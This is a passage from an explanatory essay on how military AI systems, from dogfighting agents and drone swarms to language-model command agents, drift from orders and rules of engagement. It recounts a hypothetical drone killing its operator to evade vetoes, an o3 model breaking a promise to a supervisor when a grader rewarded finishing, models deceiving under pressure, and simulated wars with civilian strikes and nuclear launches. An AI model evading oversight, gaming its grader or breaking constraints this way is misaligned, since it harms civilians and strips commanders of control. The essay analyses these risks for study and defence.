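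The developers had to add the missing rules before the live flights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that contained no rules on how "not to break the airplane". *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives some of the other limits. A fight had to stop if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another. Before flying, an agent was also expected to win more than 90% of the matches in which it attacked and lose fewer than 10% of those in which it defended.

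Some rules emerged only during test flights. Test pilots complained that the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its range. Engineers built the rule into the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, compared with 100 feet in the simulator. The safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes a statement by Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, that there were "no violations of the training rules".

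This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can get an aggressive agent to follow rules when they set out to teach them. The team changed the training, encoded safety algorithms and kept pilots on board, but the published accounts don't separate the effects of these measures. With only 21 flights, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 13% per flight at 95% confidence, even if every flight had used identical software, and engineers sometimes revised the software within a day. The military withheld the win–loss record, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), so outsiders can't tell how much the rules reduced fighting performance.

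The published limits concern altitude, distance and stress on the airframe, which an aircraft can measure or calculate. It can check the 300-metre limit around the clinic in the same way. It cannot check compliance with the duty to spare civilians this way, because no instrument on the drone measures whether the men in a pickup are police.

In April 2026 the X-62A was used to test "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, according to a U.S. Air Force (2026) photo caption. DARPA (2026) announced that, by July, an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop.

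### The "rogue drone" that never flew

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. The drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused to allow a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator so that it could keep earning points. When its trainers subtracted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send refusals.

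The story went viral as an account of a real test. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation and that its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment". Hamilton also said he had misspoken.

The thought experiment shows how a score can reward a system for evading its operator's vetoes. Suppose ten threats appear, the system earns 10 points for destroying each one, and the operator vetoes three of the shots. A policy that obeys earns 70 points, while one that evades the vetoes earns 100. Subtracting points for killing the operator closes off one way of evading them, but the system could still destroy the communications tower that relays them.

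Hamilton chose the outcome, so the story doesn't show that a learning algorithm would ever find this behaviour. For that to happen, a simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as objects the drone could destroy, and destroying them would have to stop the vetoes. Many simulators would probably leave both out. The policy would also have to produce the behaviour by chance often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it.

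Even then, destroying the tower raises the score only if the drone may fire without an answer. If the software requires explicit approval for each shot, destroying the tower reduces the score to zero. The problem is more likely when the operator has only a veto, and the drone would not need to attack anyone. If the radio link fails behind a certain ridge, a policy that happens to patrol there receives fewer vetoes and scores more, so the algorithm will favour it. This seems more likely than an attack on the operator, and testers might easily mistake it for a harmless preference.

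### Could a cyber-defence agent pose as the Red Cross?

A system can break the law of armed conflict without firing anything. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, argue that software defending a military network could learn to disguise it as a Red Cross network. ("IHL" is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict.)

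The argument starts with a military telling an agent to minimise successful cyberattacks by whatever means it discovers. The agent could learn from past data or the internet that attackers tend to spare the Red Cross. Such agents can often deploy decoys that imitate other organisations' systems. If imitating the Red Cross reduces attacks from a law-abiding enemy, the agent will do it, and its operators may never know.

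The operators' ignorance would not make this lawful. Perfidy, which means harming an enemy by abusing its trust in legal protection, requires an intent to deceive. But Kwik and Wiese read the ban on misusing protected emblems as absolute, so misuse is a breach even if nobody intended it and nobody was deceived. Posing as an ordinary civilian network appears to be lawful if the purpose is purely defensive. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an emblem online, where a domain name or an IP address might identify the Red Cross without displaying a red cross.

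The agent probably has the means to disguise a military network as a Red Cross one, although an agent that can only choose from a fixed menu of decoys could not invent this disguise. It is less certain that the agent would discover the trick. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator will find it only if somebody programmed the simulated attackers to spare the Red Cross. An agent that can read the internet could get the idea from text, but past data might mislead it. Attackers may leave Red Cross systems alone because those systems hold no military secrets, in which case the disguise would do little to protect a military network.

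It is also uncertain how many attackers would hold back. Criminals may not care about the emblem, and automated scans may not check for it. In 2022, the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people. But the advantage need not be large. If a lawful civilian disguise stopped 30% of attacks and a Red Cross disguise stopped 31%, an algorithm that counted only attacks would select the Red Cross disguise.

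The scenario is therefore possible, mainly for agents with a lot of freedom and some ability to read, but Kwik and Wiese report no experiment. Someone could run one with little effort by adding attackers who respect the emblem to an existing simulator. Kwik and Wiese suggest extra training on examples that teach the agent which domains, signs and addresses it must not imitate. This would make the breach less likely but not rule it out, whereas a separate program could block listed disguises outright. They also recommend digital emblems with certificates that are hard to fake, which the Red Cross has already tested at a NATO cyber centre's exercise. If attackers spared only certified systems, the agent would gain nothing by displaying a fake emblem.

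### Narrow training with broad effects

A dogfighting agent typically learns only from simulated fights. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, and developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour far beyond that job.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers altered the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect did not appear. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the model's conduct as well as on the code itself.

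Later work has found that the misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. None of the strong runs learned the task equally well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning could also help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might use this to decide which questions to check first.

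Militaries already have their own language models. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Scale AI's Defense Llama, for tasks such as command and targeting, and the Chinese military's ChatBIT, both at the demonstration stage. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether military fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment, so any conclusion has to rest on the civilian experiments.

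Those experiments do not imply that teaching a model about weapons will corrupt it. Openly labelled examples of lawful targeting look more like the security class than the hidden holes. Records of staff cutting corners are more worrying. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes the command system for the supply road on old mission logs, and in some of them tired operators entered a score of 0.87 as 0.90 to get permission to fire. The contractor might expect the model to learn to round up scores, but the civilian results suggest that it might also become less honest about ammunition, casualties or its own mistakes.

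Training on a score that can be gamed may have a similar effect. Earlier studies cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on open cheating makes it misbehave more elsewhere. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable partly prevents this. None of this obviously applies to the X-62A's agents or the drones' vehicle classifier, because a network trained only on flying or on pictures has learned no patterns of human conduct to generalise from.

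### Playing to the grader

The policy that fired near the clinic did not need any representation of the program that scored it. A language model can have one, because its training text describes how developers train models and it has itself been trained on many graded tasks. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its output.

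Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about what the grader preferred. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as the users, preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behaved differently, each doing what it had been taught the grader preferred, the model was reward-seeking.

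They applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed it to finish a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
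|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late model mostly followed the grader anyway, and the gap between the conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

When Højmark and colleagues set two other authorities against each other, such as users against leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the growth came from later models simply learning better from documents in general. The growth was clear in some coding tests and mixed in others.

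In the drone case, suppose a contractor trains the command system with reinforcement learning in exercises, where an automated umpire subtracts points for every ROE breach it logs. A system that learns to follow the commander's orders and one that learns only to avoid the umpire's penalties will behave identically as long as the umpire catches every breach. On a real night without an umpire, the second system may not keep to the 300-metre rule. If the umpire has a known blind spot, the two systems could behave differently even in the exercise.

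How far the finding applies to a military model depends on how that model is trained. It applies most directly to coding agents, which armed forces also use, and the researchers limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. It is a reasonable warning for a command system trained by reinforcement learning against an automated grader. Fine-tuning a model only on military documents, without a grader, probably adds little reward-seeking, but the model may already have some from its original training. A military would normally start from a released model with safety training, which the o3 versions lacked. Safety training may help less than hoped, because it can also teach a model what graders reward in the situations it covers.

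Developers also cannot rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs that it was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

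## How language-model agents misread orders

Even a language model that picked up no bad habits in training can depart from its orders, because it first has to work out what they mean. An ordinary autopilot avoids this kind of mistake because a person has already turned the order into coordinates and times. Armed forces still want machines that take orders in everyday words. Davidovic (*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, 2026) cites a $100 million prize that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in January 2026 for software to direct autonomous vehicles. The unit wants people to give commands in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

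### From a sentence to an effect

Suppose an officer sends the agentic command system at headquarters this order at 22:00: "Keep the supply road clear until 06:00 for the relief convoy. ROE as issued." The agent gets from the text to an effect on the road in five steps:

1. Software combines the order, the ROE, the map and the latest reports into one long text for the model.
2. The model interprets the order. "Clear" could mean free of threats or free of vehicles.
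3. The model divides the task into sub-goals. If it has taken "clear" to mean free of vehicles, these might be to find every vehicle, turn back those that approach and remove any that stay.
4. The agent calls tools, which are other programs it can command. One call sends a drone low over a lorry, and another tells a checkpoint to lower its barrier.
5. Drivers turn round and the barrier closes. New reports describe these effects, and the cycle starts again.

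At 05:10 the relief convoy arrives at a closed barrier. The agent has kept to the ROE, since nobody has fired, and the road is clear in the sense the agent understood, but the agent has completely failed to achieve what the commander intended.

The outcome could be worse if armed guards ride on the relief lorries, because the classifier may then correctly score the lorries at 0.94. Two kilometres from the clinic, they would pass both ROE tests, and the agent has a sub-goal of removing vehicles that refuse to turn back. Only a correct understanding of what the road is for would protect the convoy.

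A current model would probably not make this mistake if it had the whole order in front of it and knew that the lorries were the convoy. Either condition can fail during a long night. The agent may shorten the order to "keep road clear" when it condenses its own notes, and reports may describe a convoy that arrives late and from the wrong direction as "six lorries, armed, unidentified".

Davidovic describes the same process on a larger scale. An agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might create sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. With each change, the agent reinterprets what the commander wanted. Even a written rule about when to consult a human needs interpreting. If the rule is "ask when in doubt", the agent determines what counts as doubt.

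### Where the meaning slips

Western armies deliberately leave gaps in their orders, following the principle of "what not how", which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies to robots. A lieutenant told to "keep the road clear" knows that ambulances may use it and that keeping it empty serves no purpose, so no one writes this down. A language model's training text contains a lot about convoys, but nothing about that afternoon's briefing or the commander's habit of using "clear" to mean "safe".

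An agent can also mistake a remark for an order. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, covers cases in which an agent treats a question, a request for a draft or a conditional statement as permission to act. If the commander types "Could we close the north end if those trucks come back?", the agent should answer the question without closing the north end. To pass the framework's test, an agent must check the intent and the target, and change nothing until the user explicitly authorises the action. In military use, however, an agent that waits for confirmation while the radio link is down may leave the convoy without cover.

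The mission and the ROE may conflict, as when an armed truck waits for a convoy 250 metres from a clinic. Soldiers know that the ROE take precedence. A language model receives both as text, which does not show which one takes precedence unless someone writes it down. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives each rule a priority level for a model that helps to guard a checkpoint. One critical rule states that operator instructions cannot override the ROE, and another requires the model to default to defensive monitoring if someone's intent is ambiguous. Under such rules, the agent should watch the truck, report it and let the commander decide whether to hold the convoy.

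Agents still have to interpret written rules. The checkpoint rules forbid entry to restricted zones "unless a verified threat is present", which leaves open what counts as verified. Experience can also lead an agent to lower a numerical threshold. In an example from Davidovic, an agent remembers that tree shade once altered the colour of a certain type of vehicle, so it proceeds at a lower confidence the next time. This may be a reasonable adjustment for shade, but on the supply road it would allow the agent to fire at a score of 0.84 unless a separate program blocked the shot.

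Agents also look up information themselves, and they may follow instructions they find in it. Richard and colleagues point out that retrieved text can function as both data and command, so an enemy can plant orders in a document that the agent is likely to read. A check of the document's format would not catch them. An agent can also wrongly follow an instruction that no enemy planted. Suppose it searches the checkpoint's log and finds last week's instruction, "No heavy vehicles after 05:00", which has expired but is not marked as expired. If the agent applies it, it will stop the relief lorries even if it understood the word "clear" correctly.

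### Initiative or disobedience?

Headquarters may not notice such mistakes, because a misreading can look like initiative, as with the drones that stayed airborne for the late convoy. Richard and colleagues also see a problem of authority. They distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as events unfold. An agent that reorders priorities is exercising control, even though nobody chose to delegate that authority to it.

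Suppose that at 04:40 the agent moves four of the six drones to the north end of the road. It may have read a report of armed trucks gathering there, or it may have taken "clear" to mean free of vehicles and sent the drones where traffic is heaviest. The commander sees the same four tracks on the screen either way. By 05:00 the team with the spare batteries has driven north, and an infantry patrol has moved south to fill the gap. Both moves make sense given the drones' new positions, so the overall picture looks consistent to the commander, even though nobody has checked why the agent moved the drones.

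Engineers can test whether the report sent the drones north by replaying the night with and without it. A single replay proves little, because language models often produce different outputs from the same input. If the drones go north in 18 of 20 replays with the report, it was probably the reason if they do so in only 3 of 20 without it, but probably not if they do so in 17. The engineers also have to restore the agent's memory as it stood at 04:40. Davidovic notes that an agent with a memory can respond differently to situations that look identical to an observer, so the observer can't tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

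Even a clear result shows only that the report influenced the agent. The agent could have reacted to sound intelligence and still misread the intent, for instance by going north to turn back all traffic instead of only the armed trucks.

Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use language-model agents to merge battlefield data or manage battles in lethal operations, because neither the commander's intent nor the developer's would adequately explain the outcome. The argument is persuasive for an agent that sets its own sub-goals for hours, drawing on a memory that nobody inspects. It is weaker for an agent that can only choose among six patrol routes, because the intent of the officer who drew up the routes still explains most of what happens.

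### Allies with different rules

A coalition's agents can depart from plans or rules of engagement (ROE) even if each one reads its own country's orders correctly. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which every ally runs its own agentic system under its own ROE, secrecy rules and chain of authority. A coalition agent then combines the systems' outputs, which include summaries in ordinary language.

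Suppose three of the six drones belong to country A, which uses the ROE already described. The other three belong to country B, whose ROE require a score of at least 95% and a distance of at least 500 metres from the clinic. B's agent reports, "Our drones can engage armed vehicles on the southern stretch." This is true, but it omits the score and distance limits. The coalition agent assigns B the southern stretch, which runs past the clinic. At 03:20 a truck with a score of 92% appears 400 metres from the clinic. A's ROE would allow its drones to fire, but B's forbid it because the score is too low and the truck is too close to the clinic.

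If software on B's drones enforces the national limits, the truck gets through and the coalition's plan fails. If the drones carry out the coalition agent's instructions, B breaks its own ROE. The coalition agent might instead have B's drone pass the truck's position to one of A's. Whether B may help find a target that it may not attack is for B's government to decide, but the agent could in effect make that decision within a second by sending the coordinates.

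Applying the strictest limits to all six drones would avoid the conflict, but A's drones would then have to let the truck go. The coalition agent would also need to know every country's limits, and governments may keep their ROE secret even from allies. Sending limits as numbers in fixed fields would at least prevent B's agent from leaving them out of a summary, but it would not settle who is responsible. Richard and colleagues warn that connecting a new national system changes what each country is responsible for, without any national authority having a say.

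### Drift and pressure over a long task

An agent may also understand its order at 22:00 but have stopped following it by 05:00. This can happen through goal drift, an agent's gradual movement away from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. They told a language-model agent to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and then exposed it to pressure towards another, such as profit. The pressure came from news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which directly told the agent to change its goal.

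Their drift score measures how far the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. The score is φ_b − φ_e, where φ_b is the share on an undisturbed run and φ_e is the share under pressure, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent whose share drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. For the drones, one could use the share of flying time spent over the road instead.

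Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each setting. Under a plain prompt, agents told to maximise profit drifted towards low emissions, with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions drifted towards profit, with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The agents drifted in both directions, but the larger drift towards low emissions suggests that the models' trained-in dispositions also played a part.

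In another experiment, closer to a night on the supply road, researchers gave an agent a temporary goal and told it to return to its main goal afterwards. The longer an agent had pursued the temporary goal, the less fully it returned to the main one. Part of this drift came from inaction, as the agent kept investments it should have sold. A command system that sends two drones to search for a crashed aircraft at 01:00 could similarly leave them in the search area after the search ends. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

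Stronger wording reduced the drift in every model. The stronger prompt told the agent that its "one and only goal" was, for example, to maximise profits, and that it should ignore emissions completely. This works for an investor with one objective, but a commander should hesitate to copy it, because "Your one and only goal is to keep the road open" might keep the drones over the road even if the clinic suffers.

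An agent can pursue its goal so firmly that it breaks a rule to reach it. Benchmarks test for this by putting agents under pressure to deliver results. According to Richard and colleagues, M. Q. Li and colleagues (2026) found that many leading models under such pressure violate constraints or deceive over several steps, and that newer generations are not reliably safer. Pressure for results mainly threatens the ROE, whereas drift mainly threatens the plan and the commander's intent. A remedy for one may therefore worsen the other, although nobody seems to have tested this with military orders.

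Legitimate changes of objective also cause trouble. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which agents completed most tasks but adapted slowly or recovered badly when the user changed the goal partway through. If the commander moves the convoy to another road at 03:00, an agent that is slow to adapt will keep guarding the old one.

### What language models do in simulated wars

Several researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries or forces. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets the models choose. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 30, ranging from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee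 camp, and another five were strikes on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as a port or a power station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
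| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike per turn, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Chance of a civilian strike per turn, turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Six countries could take up to 252 actions between them in a simulation, not counting messages. Random choices for all 252 would have produced roughly 40 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But when the models did hit civilians, it was not by mistake, because the list of actions described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm". Dual-use strikes are weaker evidence of unlawful targeting, because some of them would be lawful.

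Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a score for expected civilian deaths, based on the three deadliest matching events in a database of real conflicts. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The scores are rough, and the paper lists a refugee camp as 86 in one place and 64 in another. The rise could reflect goal drift, but it could equally reflect retaliation, since the countries bombed one another throughout.

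The models were prompted to treat their decisions as if real lives depended on them, but the prompts did not mention rules of engagement or the law of war. The experiment therefore tests whether a model observes limits that the prompts did not state, as any officer should, and all three models sometimes failed to.

Drinkall adapted the code from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which found that several models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

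Later models still escalate, but under different conditions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players independently chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two of these resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

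GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. Still, the orders on the supply road also have a deadline, and an agent that holds fire at 02:00 might not do so at 05:50. Testers who simulate only the middle of the night would miss this change.

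In one move, Claude called the scenario's remark that "this opportunity may not come again" an "instruction". It combined this with its role as the aggressor, concluded that it had to press its advantage, and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The case resembles that of the expired instruction in the checkpoint's log.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advises a country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The country has nuclear weapons, its opponent has none, and a launch guarantees victory. The prompt states that the leadership expects to win and does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

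GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, even when its side was certain to win. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing and never when its side was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its side was certain to win. This rose to 93% when Sonnet was told to write all its analysis in English, and was 37% when it was told to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English. Two allies whose staffs work in different languages could therefore give the same model the same order and get different advice.

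### Role-play or evidence?

A sceptic can argue that these experiments measure role-play, because models given a few paragraphs about invented countries, a menu full of weapons and an expectation of victory will continue the war story. Half of the actions on Drinkall's list were strikes, and he acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. None of the models had ROE to follow, a lawyer to consult or a superior who could reject their decisions.

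GPT-5.2's results support the sceptic. It launched in every run of the board game in English, but it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, where the enemy could strike back. A launch rate such as "100%" therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt, and nobody can use it to predict how the model would behave in a headquarters.

This sensitivity to wording is also the best reply to the sceptic, because officers will write thin prompts too, especially when tired and under fire, and they won't know which words matter. If an instruction about the language of the analysis can more than double the rate of nuclear launches, a commander has reason to worry about how a model will interpret "clear". The comparisons between models are also more reliable than the absolute rates. Given the same prompts and options, LLaMA-3.1 made almost four times as many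 civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5. The experiments therefore give good evidence that wording and choice of model affect the use of force, but almost none about how often a well-briefed military agent would break its ROE.

Researchers have begun to test models on the rules themselves. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) draws its questions from American documents on the law of war, the ROE and military ethics. It tests whether a model can identify a rule, but not whether it will apply that rule seven hours into a task. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and had experts in military law annotate them. In the legal part of the test, a tactically attractive option conflicts with the law, for instance because the enemy is using human shields. Of the nine models tested, the leading commercial ones mostly complied, while small models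 suited to hardware in the field broke the law in nearly 70% of cases at worst. This matters because a drone that loses its link to headquarters has to rely on whatever model fits on board.

Li and colleagues also found that violations fell when the models reasoned step by step, whereas in Touchent's study, asking for written analysis in English made launches more common. The results may differ because reasoning amplifies whatever the prompt emphasises. The scenarios built from real conflicts contained legal problems to reason about, while the only goal in the board game was to win.

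A better experiment would give the agent a complete order, written ROE, a map and a stream of reports, and let it run for a simulated eight-hour night. The agent could ask a commander and a legal adviser questions, and could decline to act. Staff officers would work through the same simulation with the same information. Drinkall notes that his study lacks such a human baseline, and without one nobody can tell whether an agent's error rate is worse than the rate armies already accept.

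The experimenters would then change one thing at a time. They could replace "clear" with "open to friendly traffic", delay the convoy, plant an expired instruction in the log or give half the drones a second country's ROE. They would count departures from the plan, the intent and the ROE separately, and record how often the agent asked before acting. They would need far more than 30 runs per version, because ruling out a breach rate above 1% per night at 95% confidence takes about 300 nights without a breach.

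## How interacting systems depart from orders together

Machines that work together can also depart from their orders even when each one has learned good behaviour and interpreted its orders correctly. They respond to one another, and their combined responses can produce behaviour that nobody ordered.

### How local rules produce group behaviour

In a swarm, each machine typically follows rules about its nearest neighbours and has no plan for the whole group. Suppose six drones guard a ten-kilometre road, starting at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 kilometres. The two at the ends stay there, and once a minute each of the other four flies to the midpoint between its two neighbours' last reported positions. Then the drone at 4 kilometres returns to base because its battery is low.

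| Minutes after the loss | Positions of the remaining drones (km) | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 6, 8, 10 | 4 km |
| 1 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 10 | 3 km |
| 2 | 0, 2.5, 5.5, 7.5, 10 | 3 km |
| 3 | 0, 2.75, 5, 7.75, 10 | 2.75 km |
| Eventually | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 2.5 km |

The gap closes even though each of the three remaining inner drones uses only two positions and has no data on the length of the road, the size of the swarm or the correct spacing. An engineer who inspected one drone's software would find the midpoint rule but nothing about even spacing.

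Such rules can also have unwanted effects. Suppose the designers add a rule for replacing a lost end drone: a drone that hears no neighbour on one side flies to that end of the road. While all six drones are still in the air, the enemy jams the radio link between the third and the fourth. The third drone flies to the far end, the fourth flies to the near end, and each group of three spreads out along the whole road. Although every drone has followed its rules, both groups now have drones at 0, 5 and 10 kilometres, and they may both fire at the same truck because neither receives the other's messages. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) counts the behaviour of armed drones that lose contact with their swarm among the main concerns about such weapons.

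An engineer can at least read a midpoint rule, but when developers train a whole swarm together by reinforcement learning, the rules are spread across the numbers inside neural networks. Wood and colleagues warn that such a swarm may behave in ways alien to human reasoning. People would then struggle to supervise it during a mission or to work out afterwards what to change.

### One sighting counted three times

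A swarm whose members all meet their specifications can also break the ROE. Suppose 5% of the vehicles on the supply road are armed. Drone A photographs a long object under a tarpaulin in a pickup. Such objects appear on 60% of armed vehicles and 10% of unarmed ones, so the sighting is six times as likely if the pickup is armed.

The software updates its estimate with Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

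new odds = old odds × 6

A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. The sighting raises the odds to 6/19, which is a probability of 6/(6 + 19), or 24%. Counting gives the same result. Among 1,000 vehicles, 50 are armed and 30 of those show a long object, as do 95 of the 950 unarmed vehicles. So 30 of the 125 vehicles showing a long object are armed, which is 24%.

Drone A sends its sighting to drones B, C and D. B and C pass it on to D in their own reports. D now has three reports of a long object on the same pickup, and its software treats them as three independent sightings.

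| Sightings counted | Odds that the pickup is armed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/19 | 5% |
| One | 6/19 | 24% |
| Two | 36/19 | 65% |
| Three | 216/19 | 92% |

The result is above the 90% threshold, so D fires. But the evidence supports only a 24% probability that the vehicle is armed, so about three in four vehicles the swarm attacked this way would be unarmed.

No component has malfunctioned. A's estimate was correct, B and C forwarded it accurately, and D's multiplication would have been right for independent reports. The program that blocks shots below 0.90 also worked. But the authority that issued the ROE set that threshold to require strong evidence, and B and C added no evidence by forwarding an estimate based on A's one photograph. A contractor might still argue that D complied with the ROE, because its software rated the pickup above 90%.

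As with the early battery changes, testers who flew one drone at a time would never see this error. How often it occurs depends on which drones are within radio range of one another when a suspicious vehicle appears. A swarm that splits and later regains contact is at particular risk because both halves hold copies of the sightings from before the split.

### How to count each sighting once

The problem is well known in research on sensor networks. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls it "rumor propagation" or "data incest" and explains that a network becomes overconfident and wrong if it fails to account for shared information.

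The simplest fix is to label every sighting with the drone, camera and time. D then finds the same label on all three reports, multiplies the odds by 6 only once, gets 24% and holds its fire. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) describes a similar method for robots that classify objects together, in which robots can relay one another's information and the receiving robot filters out whatever it already has.

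The repair is harder if the drones send only their conclusions, such as "65% armed". D then has to divide out the information that the senders share:

combined odds = odds from B × odds from C ÷ odds from what B and C share

Suppose B has A's sighting and an independent one of its own, which gives odds of 36/19, while C has only A's sighting, which gives 6/19. The information they share, A's sighting and the starting estimate of 5%, also gives 6/19. Multiplying B's odds by C's and dividing by the shared odds gives 36/19, or 65%, which is correct for two independent sightings.

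This works only if D can find out what B and C share. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a network in which a receiver can subtract a source that it would otherwise count three times. Without a direct link to that source, the receiver can no longer subtract it exactly. D could be in the same position if it heard from B and C but never from A.

A cautious designer could make D treat all reports of unknown origin as a single sighting. Three drones that had independently seen signs of a weapon would then produce a rating of 24% instead of 92%, and an armed truck might reach the convoy. The commander should know which of the two errors the designers were more willing to risk.

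Labels also don't make sightings independent. If three drones photograph the same tarpaulin from the same side, their reports have three different labels but provide little more evidence than a single report would.

### Four pathways in teams of AI agents

Similar problems can occur in command software that consists of several language-model agents. One agent writes text that the next has to interpret, so no specification fixes in advance what passes between them. Richard and colleagues identify four pathways that can lead such a system to behave in ways that tests of its components would miss.

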